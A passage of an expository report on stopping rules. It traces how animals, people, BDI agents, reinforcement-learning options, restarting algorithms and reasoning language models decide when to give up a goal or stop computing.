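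The claim that passivity is the "default" means that animals don't have to learn to respond passively to long-lasting trouble. They may still be active at first. The dogs with no earlier shocks jumped the barrier readily, and zebrafish struggle before they give up. Passivity also has more than one mechanism. Zebrafish slightly older than those Mu and colleagues studied also become immobile when they receive shocks they cannot escape, but the brain region that stands out is the ventral habenula, which overlaps little with the circuit that responds to futile swimming.

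### Renewed effort, anger, low mood and release

People often hold a goal for years, and giving it up can take a long time. In *Consequences of Commitment to and Disengagement from Incentives* (1975), the American psychologist Eric Klinger proposed that people typically give up a goal in stages. Someone who meets an obstacle first tries harder and finds the goal more attractive. If the extra effort fails, she grows angry. If she still can't reach the goal, her mood drops and she loses interest in it, and often in other things too. Eventually she recovers and is no longer preoccupied with the goal. Klinger regarded the low mood as a normal part of giving up a goal, not necessarily a sign of illness.

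The early stages have parallels in animals. In an experiment by Amsel and Roussel (1952), rats ran along an alley to one food box and then to another. When the first box was unexpectedly empty, they ran faster to the second. Pigeons that stop receiving food for pecking will attack another pigeon nearby. The zebrafish's burst of swimming before it goes passive is another parallel, although nobody knows whether fish have anything like moods.

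Motivational intensity theory, which Brehm and Self set out in 1989, predicts a similar curve without mentioning emotion. In this theory, people put in only as much effort as a task requires, so effort rises as the task gets harder. It drops sharply when success becomes impossible or would take more effort than the goal is worth. People therefore try hardest just before they give up, and an observer could easily mistake that effort for a sign that they will never quit.

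Some evidence supports the last part of Klinger's sequence. Wrosch and Miller (2009) followed adolescent girls and found that those with more depressive symptoms at the start later became better at letting go of goals, and that this improvement predicted fewer symptoms afterward. But a low mood that spreads to everything is a poor way to end a single goal, because it also makes the alternatives less attractive and so gives the person less reason to move on.

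### Mood as a signal of progress

Simon had tied emotion to the interruption of one goal by something more urgent. In *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect* (1990), Charles Carver and Michael Scheier tied it to progress on the current goal. They describe a person pursuing a goal as having two feedback loops. The first compares where she is with where she wants to be. The second compares how fast she is closing that gap with how fast she expects to close it, and its result is what she feels. She feels good when her rate of progress, v, exceeds the rate she expects, v*, and bad when v falls below v*.

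A writer who expects to write two pages a day will be pleased with three, even if most of the book is still unwritten, and unhappy with one, even if she is close to finishing. Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) tested whether mood depends on the rate of progress in this way by giving people false scores over several rounds of a task. Everyone ended with the same score, but some people's scores had risen to that level and others' had fallen to it. Mood improved in the people whose scores had risen, relative to the others. This supports the theory, although a rising score also gives people reason to expect a higher one next time, and that expectation alone could have improved their mood.

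The formula resembles the marginal value theorem but uses a different standard. The forager's standard is what it could earn elsewhere, so it has a reason to leave when its returns fall below that. The writer's standard is what she expected of this goal, so she will feel bad about a book that is still the best use of her time if she expected too much of it, and may be content with one that is going nowhere if she expected little.

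Carver and Scheier propose that someone who falls behind pauses to consider her chances. If she is confident enough, she tries harder, and if she has serious doubts, she withdraws. Feeling bad prompts her to consider whether to stop, but her decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed, as it did for the agent with five attempts.

### Letting go, and taking up something new

For most of the field's history, psychologists studying motivation concentrated on how people stick to goals. Kappes and Schattke (2022), in *You have to let go sometimes*, review the smaller body of work on how people give them up. They point out that a person can withdraw effort, thoughts and feelings from a goal separately, and perhaps at different times. Experiments that time how long people work on an unsolvable puzzle measure only the withdrawal of effort.

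The difference matters when someone has stopped acting on a goal but still wants it. Hubley and Scholer asked people about such "frozen" goals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept many from pursuing their plans. People with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, anxiety and depression, and so did people who brooded over them. In this report's terms, these goals were suspended, and people still had them on their minds.

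Putting a goal aside can help if the person chooses to do it. Mayer and Freund gave people two goals that competed for their time, and had them either shelve one for later or give it up for good. Both groups felt less conflict afterwards, and those who shelved the goal felt less regret than those who gave it up. Some of them did not return to the goal when they could, even though they had met no further failure. By then they had come to value it about as little as the people who had been told to give it up.

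Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study whether some people are generally better than others at dealing with goals they cannot reach. Their questionnaire asks people how easily they reduce their effort and commitment when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, and how readily they find other goals. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues used it with 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. Letting go and taking up new goals could both be associated with greater well-being, and sometimes the association for one depended on the other.

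In a 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath found that quality of life correlated only weakly with letting go of goals (about 0.08) and with taking up new ones (about 0.19). Squaring these correlations shows that letting go can account for less than 1% of the variation in quality of life between people, and taking up new goals for about 4%. Letting go was related mainly to having fewer bad feelings, and hardly at all to having more good ones. This makes sense if dropping a goal removes a source of distress but puts nothing in its place.

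Correlations like these can't show that letting go of a goal makes people feel better. People who already feel well may find it easier to let go, and people with more money, friends or free time may have both better lives and more goals to turn to. Studies that follow people over time can show which change came first, but not whether some third factor caused both.

Another limit of the questionnaire is that it measures what people do once they have to stop, on the assumption that they are right to stop. A person could score high because she accepts real losses gracefully or because she gives up on everything a little early. Research on what Veronika Brandstätter and colleagues call an "action crisis" deals more directly with the decision to stop. In an action crisis, a person who has met repeated setbacks is torn between going on and giving up, and starts to reconsider whether the goal is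 attainable and desirable. Kappes and Schattke report that the goal usually comes to seem less attainable and less desirable over time, and that the decline in desirability in particular is associated with better well-being. They add that nobody yet knows how people move from pursuing a goal to dropping it.

### Persisting because of what is already spent

Someone who has spent years or money on a goal may keep pursuing it for that reason alone, even though she cannot get either back. Economists call this the sunk-cost effect.

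Past spending should affect the decision to continue only through what it has changed about the costs and earnings still ahead. Suppose a company expects a project to cost 10 million and earn 12 million. After it has spent 6 million, forecast earnings fall to 5 million. The whole project will now lose money, but the company should still finish it, because finishing costs another 4 million and brings in 5 million. If the forecast had fallen to 3 million, the company should stop and accept a loss of 6 million, because finishing would raise it to 7 million. A manager who refused to continue any project that would lose money overall would wrongly stop in the first case, and one who refused to "waste" the 6 million would wrongly continue in the second.

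In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent 10 million dollars on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor started selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the remaining money to finish the plane. Only 10 of 60 would have put a last million into such a plane when the question didn't mention any earlier spending. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the earlier spending, since in the first version the money would finish a plane that was almost ready.

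Their field experiment avoids the problem. People who came to buy season tickets for a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or to receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Because the plays were the same and the prices were random, the groups should not have differed in how much they liked theatre. The difference was no longer clear in the second half of the season, which suggests that the effect of money already spent fades.

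Whether animals show the sunk cost effect is less certain. Sweis and colleagues (2018) found that mice, rats and people waiting for rewards were more likely to stay the longer they had already waited, even when the remaining wait was the same. In *Apparent Sunk Cost Effect in Rational Agents* (2022), Ott and colleagues showed that agents who ignore sunk costs can produce the same pattern. If the appeal of a reward varies from one occasion to the next, waits for unappealing rewards end early. The waits still going on after ten seconds are mostly for rewards the animal wants badly, so it is likely to stay regardless of how long it has already waited.

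People may also persist because committing to a goal changes what they notice. According to Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's 1987 Rubicon model, a person weighs her options fairly openly until she decides, then concentrates on carrying out the decision and tends to screen out information against it. This is useful because someone who reconsiders after every setback will often quit too soon, as the myopic agent did in the simulations by Analytis and colleagues. But if she screens out evidence that the goal is lost, she will keep spending time on it until the setbacks are bad enough to make her think again.

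## Planning programs that keep or drop a goal

A program's designer has to write its stopping rule, or a procedure by which the program learns one, whereas an observer has to infer an animal's rule from its behaviour. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman gave designers a reason to take stopping rules seriously. He argued that an intention is a partial plan to which a person has committed herself, not just a strong desire combined with a belief. Because she is committed, she does not reopen the question at every step, which saves a bounded agent a good deal of thought.

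Programs built on this idea are called BDI agents, after beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement the program treats as true, a desire is an outcome it ranks as worth having, and an intention is a desire it has committed to pursuing. The agent also needs a rule for when to drop an intention, because an agent that never reconsiders an intention will keep it even after changes in the world have made it pointless.

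### Persistent goals

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque centred their theory on the conditions for dropping a goal. Their main concept is the persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true or never will be. They describe such an agent as "fanatically" committed.

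They also defined a relativised version, in which the agent has a reason q for the goal and may drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write it as follows, in a form that they say differs slightly from the original:

BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL [BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q)] GOAL(◇p).

Here ◇p means that p is true at some point in the future, □¬p means that p is false from now on, and UNTIL [A] B means that B stays true until A becomes true. The agent may drop the goal only when one of the three conditions inside the brackets is met. For example, a household robot that sets out to buy flour because its owner wants a cake may stop when it has the flour, when it concludes that it can never get any, or when the owner no longer wants a cake.

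The first exit is achievement. The third matches none of Simon's four rules, but it fits his hierarchy of subroutines. If the larger goal disappears, the smaller one has no purpose, even if it is going well. This differs from interruption because the robot has no reason to come back for the flour later.

The second exit resembles discouragement but is much harder to reach, because the agent must believe that the goal will never be achieved. In the earlier example of the five attempts, the agent did best to stop after the fifth failure, when it still gave the problem a 25% chance of being solvable. After thirty failures, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but not to zero. A fanatical agent that took "never" literally would keep trying, so the designer has to decide how small a chance the agent should treat as zero.

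The definition doesn't include satisficing or impatience, but a designer can add both through the wording of the goal. The house seller's goal could be "sold for at least 150,000", or "sold by Friday", which becomes impossible on Saturday if the house is still unsold. A time limit can also enter through the reason q, and Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one use of this clause in agreements between agents. The definition doesn't cover how to set the minimum price or the deadline. It also handles a falling aspiration level awkwardly. A seller who lowers her minimum to 135,000 has dropped one persistent goal and adopted another, and she could drop the first only through one of the three exits.

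### Stopping when others are relying on the goal

When two agents share a goal, one may stop without the other knowing. In an example from Levesque and colleagues, driver A leads driver B, who doesn't know the way home. If each simply has his own persistent goal, he can follow his stopping rule correctly and still stop without telling the other. A may realise that he doesn't know where B lives, conclude that the goal is impossible and speed away. B may recognise a street, conclude that the goal is achieved and pull over.

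Even if neither of these things happens, the possibility causes misunderstandings. When A makes an odd turn, B may think A has given up, and when B stops because of engine trouble, A may think B now knows the way.

In their solution, an agent that privately discovers that the joint goal is achieved or impossible drops that goal but takes on a new one, that of making this known to both agents. The shared commitment ends fully only when both believe it has ended, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Until then, B can keep driving without checking on A, because he can count on A to tell him if he is wasting his time. The theory assumes that the agents can always reach this common understanding. If the radio is broken, the duty to report could continue indefinitely after the goal is dropped, and Levesque and colleagues suggest the expiry date partly for such cases.

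### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) let the stopping rule vary between agents. They represented the future as a tree whose branches are possible courses of events, and defined three commitment strategies.

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved the intention |
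| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved the intention, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved the intention, or no longer has it as a goal |

An agent can also use different strategies for ends and means. For example, an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means may change its goal, but until it does, it sticks to its chosen method as long as that method seems possible.

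Rao and Georgeff equate the fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true, and the relativised version with an open-minded one. But when an agent is unsure whether it can succeed, the fanatical agent stops only once it believes success is impossible, while the single-minded agent stops as soon as it no longer believes success is possible. This can happen much sooner. In this logic an agent believes only what holds in every world it considers possible, so the single-minded agent drops its intention if the goal is out of reach in even one of those worlds.

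Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that it can achieve anything it intends. An agent that thinks a problem has a one-half chance of being solvable therefore cannot intend to solve it, although it could intend to make five attempts. The best policy was to try five times, but the fanatical agent never gives up on such a problem and the single-minded agent never starts. Neither rule can express the five-attempt policy directly, because both treat belief as all or nothing.

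The logic also obscures the danger of blind commitment. One axiom states that every intention eventually ends, which rules out endless procrastination. A blindly committed agent can end an intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so Rao and Georgeff can prove that it will inevitably come to believe this. The proof holds even when the goal is out of reach, in which case the agent's belief must be false. A real program is not bound by this axiom and would keep pursuing the goal. Rao and Georgeff concede that their first theorems are less useful than one would like, partly because the results are the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

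### GOAL, a language with blind commitment built in

In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues built one of these strategies into a programming language called GOAL. Earlier agent languages mostly represented a goal as a list of things to do. GOAL stores a description of the state the agent is meant to reach, so the program can check whether the agent has reached it.

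A GOAL agent keeps one database of beliefs, Σ, and another of goals, Γ. An action changes the beliefs from Σ to Σ′. The language then automatically computes the new set of goals:

Γ′ = Γ minus every goal that follows logically from Σ′.

The default is blind commitment, meaning that the agent keeps each goal until it believes the goal has been achieved. The programmer can override this with the command drop(φ), which removes every goal that entails φ.

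The paper's example is a shopping agent that has to buy two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Bratman. Following its rules, the agent goes to an online bookshop, searches for a book it wants and doesn't have in its cart, puts the book in the cart, and pays. Once it believes that it has bought the Dennett book, that part of the goal disappears and the rules that depend on it no longer apply, so the program doesn't need a separate instruction to stop.

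If the Bratman is out of print, none of these rules ends the search. GOAL defines a run of the program as an infinite sequence of steps and skips any action that the agent cannot carry out at that moment, so the agent either repeats the search or does nothing, and keeps the goal in both cases. A programmer can add a rule that drops the goal when the agent believes the book is unavailable. This makes the agent single-minded about that goal. The agent still buys the Dennett, because wanting the Dennett does not entail wanting the Bratman. Another rule could drop the goal after ten searches or at midnight. GOAL checks for achievement after every action, but it can express discouragement and impatience only if the programmer writes rules for them.

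### Bold and cautious robots

How often an agent should check whether its goal is still worth pursuing depends on how long checking takes and how quickly the world changes, so logic alone cannot settle it. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulation to study such questions, in which a robot on a grid pushes tiles into holes while the world changes around it. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment, much as the best rule for when a forager should leave a patch depends on how food is distributed.

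In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version of Tileworld without tiles. Holes with different scores appeared on a grid, and the robot earned a hole's score by reaching it before it vanished. They measured effectiveness as the robot's score divided by the total score of all the holes that appeared. A bold robot carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, a cautious one reconsidered after every step, and a third kind fell in between. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot and how long planning took.

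The bold robot did better in slowly changing worlds, because the cautious one spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious robot could do better when the world changed quickly, but only if planning took little time, because it gave up sooner on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the next hole is always eight moves away, and making a plan takes a quarter as long as a move. The bold robot plans once and finds out only on arrival whether the hole is still there. The cautious robot plans again before every move and switches to another hole if its target has gone. A third robot, labelled "alert" in the table, plans once but checks before each move, without using any time, whether its target has gone. The table gives the average number of holes each robot reaches in the time of 100 moves.

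| Chance that a hole vanishes during one move | Bold | Cautious | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

If making a plan takes as long as a move, the cautious robot does worse than the bold one at all three rates. Its constant planning nearly doubles the time a hole has to last.

The alert robot does best throughout because it separates checking whether the goal is still possible from working out a new plan, while the cautious robot combines the two. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the alert robot is single-minded and the bold robot is blind. Kinny and Georgeff also tested robots that were bold except when particular events occurred, and found that those that reacted when the target disappeared did better than purely bold ones. However, the alert robot is assumed to notice without any effort that its goal has become impossible.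 A robot whose camera covers the whole grid may be able to do this, but the shopping agent would have to visit a web page to learn that a book is out of print.

Later experiments with Tileworld confirmed that the value of commitment depends on the environment. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge then had the agent reconsider its commitment when the expected benefit outweighed the time reconsidering would take, rather than on a fixed schedule.

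### Dropping a goal when progress stalls

An agent using the commitment strategies checks whether a goal is still possible. The agent in Rens and Moodley's (2018) *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* considers dropping a goal when it makes too little progress toward it. This agent is uncertain about the state of the world and represents its beliefs as probabilities. It calculates a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for each goal, and a goal becomes a candidate for removal when the average change in its level over recent steps falls below a threshold. The rule applies only after the agent has recorded a set number of levels, so that a new intention has a fair chance.

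In the simulations, the agent remembered five satisfaction levels, which gave four changes to average, and the threshold was 0.05. One task was to visit the corners of a six-by-six grid, where moving one cell closer to a corner raised the satisfaction level for that corner by 0.1. If the agent spent two of the four steps moving forward and two turning, it would gain 0.2, an average of 0.05 per step, and keep its intention. If it got stuck and advanced only once, the average would be 0.025, and it could drop the intention.

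The same test ends pursuit of a goal whether the agent has achieved it or become discouraged. At the corner, the agent's satisfaction reaches 1 and can rise no further, so a few steps later the average change falls below the threshold. Each goal that is not currently an intention has a desire level, which grows faster the less satisfied the goal is. A goal dropped in failure is therefore only suspended, in the terms used earlier, because it soon becomes a strong candidate again, unlike a satisfied goal.

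The agent accounts for opportunity cost roughly. It does not drop its only intention for lack of progress unless another goal can take its place. But the threshold for progress is fixed, so the agent does not make the comparison that the marginal value theorem requires between its current progress and what it could gain elsewhere. The threshold is more like the expected rate of progress in Carver and Scheier's account of mood.

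A rule based on progress suits goals that can be partly achieved. In the earlier example of the ten keys, the agent makes no progress until a key turns, so it would give up after a few failures even though its chances were improving. A robot that has to move away from a corner to get around a wall would also appear to be failing. Rens and Moodley leave the designer to choose the threshold by experiment.

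Their simulations varied the weights of the goals but not the memory or the threshold, with ten trials for each setting. With all the weight on collecting items, the agent picked up an average of 11 of the 12 on the grid in 100 actions. With the weight spread equally over five goals, it visited each corner two or three times but collected only 0.6 items. These results are evidence that a designer can steer the agent, but they don't show how much the rule for dropping stalled goals helps. Showing that would require a comparison with blind or single-minded versions of the same agent.

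### Options: sub-policies that can end anywhere

In all these designs, the designer has to choose at least one number or condition. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it can learn when to stop by the same method. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the return is the total reward from a given point on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

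In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option as a sub-policy with three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s. An option for leaving a room might have β = 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, so that it ends only on achievement. If β is 0.1 everywhere, the option lasts ten steps on average, whatever happens. In a more general version, β may also depend on what has happened since the option began, so it can include a time limit or a count of failures. A termination function can therefore express all four of Simon's rules.

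An agent with a policy for choosing among options can end an option early whenever continuing it to its normal end has a lower expected return than choosing again now. Sutton and colleagues proved that doing so does not lower the agent's expected return from any starting state, and raises it from any state where such an early end can occur. They called this interrupting an option, but the agent stops because choosing again has a higher expected return, not because something is urgent.

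For example, a robot has to reach a station 120 metres away, but it can steer only towards landmarks within 100 metres. A fountain stands exactly 100 metres from both the robot and the station. If the robot completes the option "go to the fountain" and then takes "go to the station", it travels 200 metres. But after 44 metres, the station comes within range. Going via the fountain would take another 156 metres, while going straight to the station takes 100, so the robot should turn and travel 144 metres in total. The robot has not failed to reach the fountain, which is still reachable and just as good a landmark as before, so none of the conditions under which a fanatical agent drops a goal would have let it turn.

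The proof assumes that the agent knows the two values and that comparing them uses no resources. Both assumptions cause problems when the agent has to learn its options.

### Why learned options shrink

In 2017 Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published the option-critic, a method that learns the policies inside the options and their termination functions together. The training rule adjusts β(s) according to the advantage of continuing,

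A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s),

where Q(s, o) is the expected return from continuing option o in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from choosing again. If A is negative, training raises the probability of ending the option there.

If an agent always chooses the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, o). The current option's value can't exceed that, so A is zero or negative everywhere. Training can push β up but nothing pushes it down, and over time many options shrink to a single step. This doesn't reduce the agent's return, because a policy that chooses again at every step can be as good as any other. Long options can still speed up learning, help the agent explore and reduce the computation needed for planning, but the expected return of the finished policy doesn't measure these benefits.

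Errors in the estimates make the problem worse. Suppose two options are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has a new random error at every step. The other option will look better half the time, so the agent keeps its current one for only two steps on average. With four such options, the average falls to 1.3 steps.

The remedy is to charge the agent for switching. In 2018 Harb, Bacon, Klissarov and Precup introduced a deliberation cost η, which the agent pays when it ends an option and chooses again. Continuing is then better as long as

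Q(s, o) > V(s) − η,

so an option ends only where an alternative is better by more than η. They justified the cost by Simon's argument that a bounded agent has to count the effort of deciding. In tests on Atari video games, a higher cost made options last longer, and they report improved performance as well.

With two equally good options and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the effect of the cost is large.

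| Switching cost | Average length of an option, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 59 |

A higher switching cost η also makes the agent ignore improvements. When the station came within range, turning towards it saved 56 metres, and the saving shrinks after that. A switching cost equivalent to 60 metres would therefore keep the robot going all the way to the fountain. If η is high enough, one option runs for the whole task. An agent whose options last one step behaves like the cautious Tileworld robot, and a large η makes it bold. If switching takes time or computing power, η can be set to match. Otherwise the designer has to pick it, much as Simon's seller had to pick k.

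In 2019, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced the termination critic, which trains an option's termination function on its own objective. It rewards the option for ending in a small, predictable set of states, such as doorways, which makes it easier for the agent to plan with. This encourages options to last, but they no longer end simply where ending brings the most reward.

Researchers still don't agree on which purpose is right. In a 2025 survey of this field, Martin Klissarov, Akhil Bagaria and colleagues wrote that it remains unclear what makes such structure good or which problems it helps with. MaestroMotif, a method that Klissarov and other colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, returns to explicit stopping rules that a person can read. A designer describes skills for the dungeon game NetHack in ordinary language, and a language model writes the code that determines when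 each skill may start and when it ends. The agent then learns how to carry out each skill by reinforcement learning.

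## Programs that decide how long to compute, from restarts to reasoning models

The deliberation cost described above penalizes an agent for deciding what to do next. Some programs do nothing but compute an answer to a problem, and the main resource they use is time. The simplest stopping rule for such a program is a time limit. Depending on how the running times vary, a limit can make the program hundreds of times faster or keep it from ever finishing.

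### Restarting a slow run

Some programs make random choices as they search, such as which lesson to place first in a school timetable. They return only correct answers, but two runs on the same problem can take very different amounts of time. Computer scientists call such programs Las Vegas algorithms. If a run takes too long, the user can abandon it and start again with new random choices.

Let T be the time a run would take and c the cutoff at which the user abandons it. Each run then uses min(T, c) of time, the smaller of the two, and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c). The average number of runs needed is 1/P(T ≤ c), so the expected total time is

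E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

Suppose half of all runs finish in 10 seconds and the other half in 10,000.

| Cutoff | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | never finishes |
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 1,000 seconds | 1,010 seconds |
| none | 5,005 seconds |

The best cutoff makes the program 250 times faster. If the cutoff is one second shorter, the program never finishes, but a cutoff ten times longer still saves nearly all the time. If every run takes exactly 100 seconds, restarting can only do harm, because the program never finishes with a cutoff under 100 seconds.

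The two programs differ in how their success rate changes during a run. In the first, a run that has lasted 11 seconds has no chance of finishing soon, so a fresh run is better. In the second, a run gets closer to success with every second. If the success rate is constant, restarting makes no difference, because an old run is as likely to finish soon as a new one.

When a program restarts after a set time, its current attempt ends by impatience, but the program keeps its goal. Programs that solve scheduling and logic problems often restart after a set number of dead ends instead, which is closer to discouragement.

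In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that when the distribution of running times is known, no strategy beats repeating one well-chosen cutoff. Usually nobody knows the distribution, and for that case they gave a fixed schedule of cutoffs:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of the same length, the schedule adds one twice as long. If ℓ is the expected time of the best strategy when the distribution is known, this schedule's expected time is at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that this bound has been proved tight in the worst case, so no other schedule can guarantee a better rate of growth for every distribution.

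With one second as the unit, the schedule takes about 137 seconds on average for the program with 10-second and 10,000-second runs, which is seven times the best possible but far less than 5,005. For the program that takes 100 seconds every time, the schedule takes 996 seconds, because it makes many short runs before it first allows one of 128 seconds. In both cases it loses a lot of time because it is set without knowing how long the program's runs take, but it always finishes.

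A user who solves many similar problems can learn about their running times. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies how to choose a single restart schedule for a set of problems whose running times may differ.

### What another minute of computing is worth

Some programs give no answer if they are cut off, but others always have a usable answer and keep improving it. A route planner, for example, can start with any route that reaches all the customers and then look for shorter ones. In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named such programs anytime algorithms. They still give an answer when a time limit stops them, but someone has to decide when further improvement is no longer worth the wait.

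Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general answer around 1990. They treated a computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of a computation = expected worth of the choice made after it − expected worth of the choice that looks best now − cost of the time it takes.

However uncertain a program is, more computing helps only if it might change what somebody does. Suppose a driver can take road A, which takes 60 minutes, or road B, which is equally likely to take 50 or 80. Her navigation program needs 2 minutes to find out which. Without the computation she should take A, because B averages 65 minutes. With it, she takes B half the time and saves 10 minutes when she does. That saves 5 minutes on average, or 3 after subtracting the time spent computing. If B took either 62 or 68 minutes, the computation would have no value, because she would take A whatever the result.

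To keep the estimates easy to compute, Russell and Wefald often assumed that the program would act immediately after the computation being evaluated. This undervalues computations that change the program's choice only when combined, much as looking one search ahead undervalued the search in Ross's example with two boxes.

Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein addressed a further complication in 2001: a program may have to spend time to find out how good its current answer is. Let V(q, t) be the value of the best plan when the answer has quality q at time t. For each possible further running time Δ, the rule compares two plans:

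- run for Δ and then stop, worth E[U(q′, t + Δ)];
- run for Δ and then check, worth E[V(q′, t + Δ)] − C.

Here q′ is the quality the answer will have by then, U is the value of an answer of a given quality at a given time, and C is the value lost by making a check. The program follows the plan with the highest expected value. If that plan is to stop with Δ = 0, it returns its answer at once. To calculate the expected values, the program needs a record of how quickly answers improved in earlier runs.

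Checking whether an answer is good enough can add a lot to a program's total time. Suppose a program has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a good enough answer in each minute, and has to pause for 2 minutes to find out whether it has. If it checks after every m minutes of work, the expected total time is (m + 2)/(1 − 0.9ᵐ) minutes. This is 30 minutes if it checks after every minute, 17 if it checks after every 6, and 25 if it checks after every 20. If checks took no time, checking after every minute would give an average of 10 minutes.

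Working out this plan also takes time. One could ask how much time to spend on it, then how much to spend on answering that question, and so on without end. Hansen and Zilberstein's method calculates the plan beforehand and stores it as a table, so the running program only has to look up what to do, and one calculation can serve thousands of runs. Russell and Wefald's shortcut makes each estimate so quick that there is no need to limit the time spent on it. Both methods try to optimise, but they stop the regress by satisficing at some level, where they accept a rule that is good enough without checking whether it is the best.

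### How a reasoning model ends its reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that closes the reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes two phases, in which the model first writes a reasoning trace that ends with the marker and then writes its response.

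The probability of producing the marker plays the same role as the termination function of an option. Training sets this probability, often by rewarding correct final answers, so most of the work of determining when to stop again happens before the program runs. Rewarding only correct answers does little to discourage long outputs, so developers and users also set a maximum number of tokens, which is a case of impatience.

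Unlike an anytime algorithm, a model cut off while reasoning may return nothing. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles at different reasoning effort settings. The model solved 81 times as many puzzles at the highest setting as with no reasoning, but 35% of requests at the highest setting returned no response because of timeouts or other service errors.

An experimenter can get a provisional answer from such a model by cutting the trace after B tokens, adding the closing marker herself, and letting the model answer from what it has written. Repeating this for different values of B shows how the answer changes as the reasoning gets longer.

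### Thinking too long and switching too soon

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as a model reasons for longer, then falls. Researchers call reasoning past the useful point overthinking. In mild cases, the model already has the right answer and only wastes tokens. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for a marginal gain. In worse cases, the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

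The survey also reports that when a question lacks information needed to answer it, models often identify the gap early but then speculate at length about what the user meant. Discouragement would be the appropriate stopping rule here, but the models' training seems not to have taught them to use it.

Underthinking is the tendency to drop a promising line of reasoning too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) introduced the term for models similar to OpenAI's o1. In their wrong answers, these models used on average 225% more tokens and switched between lines of thought 418% more often than in their right ones. An answer can therefore be too long overall even though the model abandoned each line of thought too soon.

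*SmartSwitch* (2025) measured underthinking on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, using a threshold of 100 tokens. Underthinking was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. The paper stresses that switching between lines of reasoning is not a fault in itself. A line's length alone cannot show that it was promising, and harder problems probably have more lines worth dropping quickly.

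Wrong answers are still longer than right ones in newer models. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, gave models 113 mathematics problems, only ten of which had known solutions.

| Model | Problems solved | Average tokens when right | Average tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 18,400 | 39,900 |
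| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 30,100 | 40,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 43,800 | 82,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16,300 | 23,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 24,700 | 63,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 18,200 | 62,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 43,500 | 59,200 |

Most of the averages for right answers are based on very few problems, but other work has found a similar pattern. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 translated textbook logic into formal code, its median reasoning was four to six times longer on the items it got wrong than on those it got right.

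These figures suggest that the longer a trace has already run, the less likely it is to end in a right answer. When that is true, a time limit loses little. The figures don't show that length caused the errors, because hard problems produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. The models might have done even worse had they stopped sooner.

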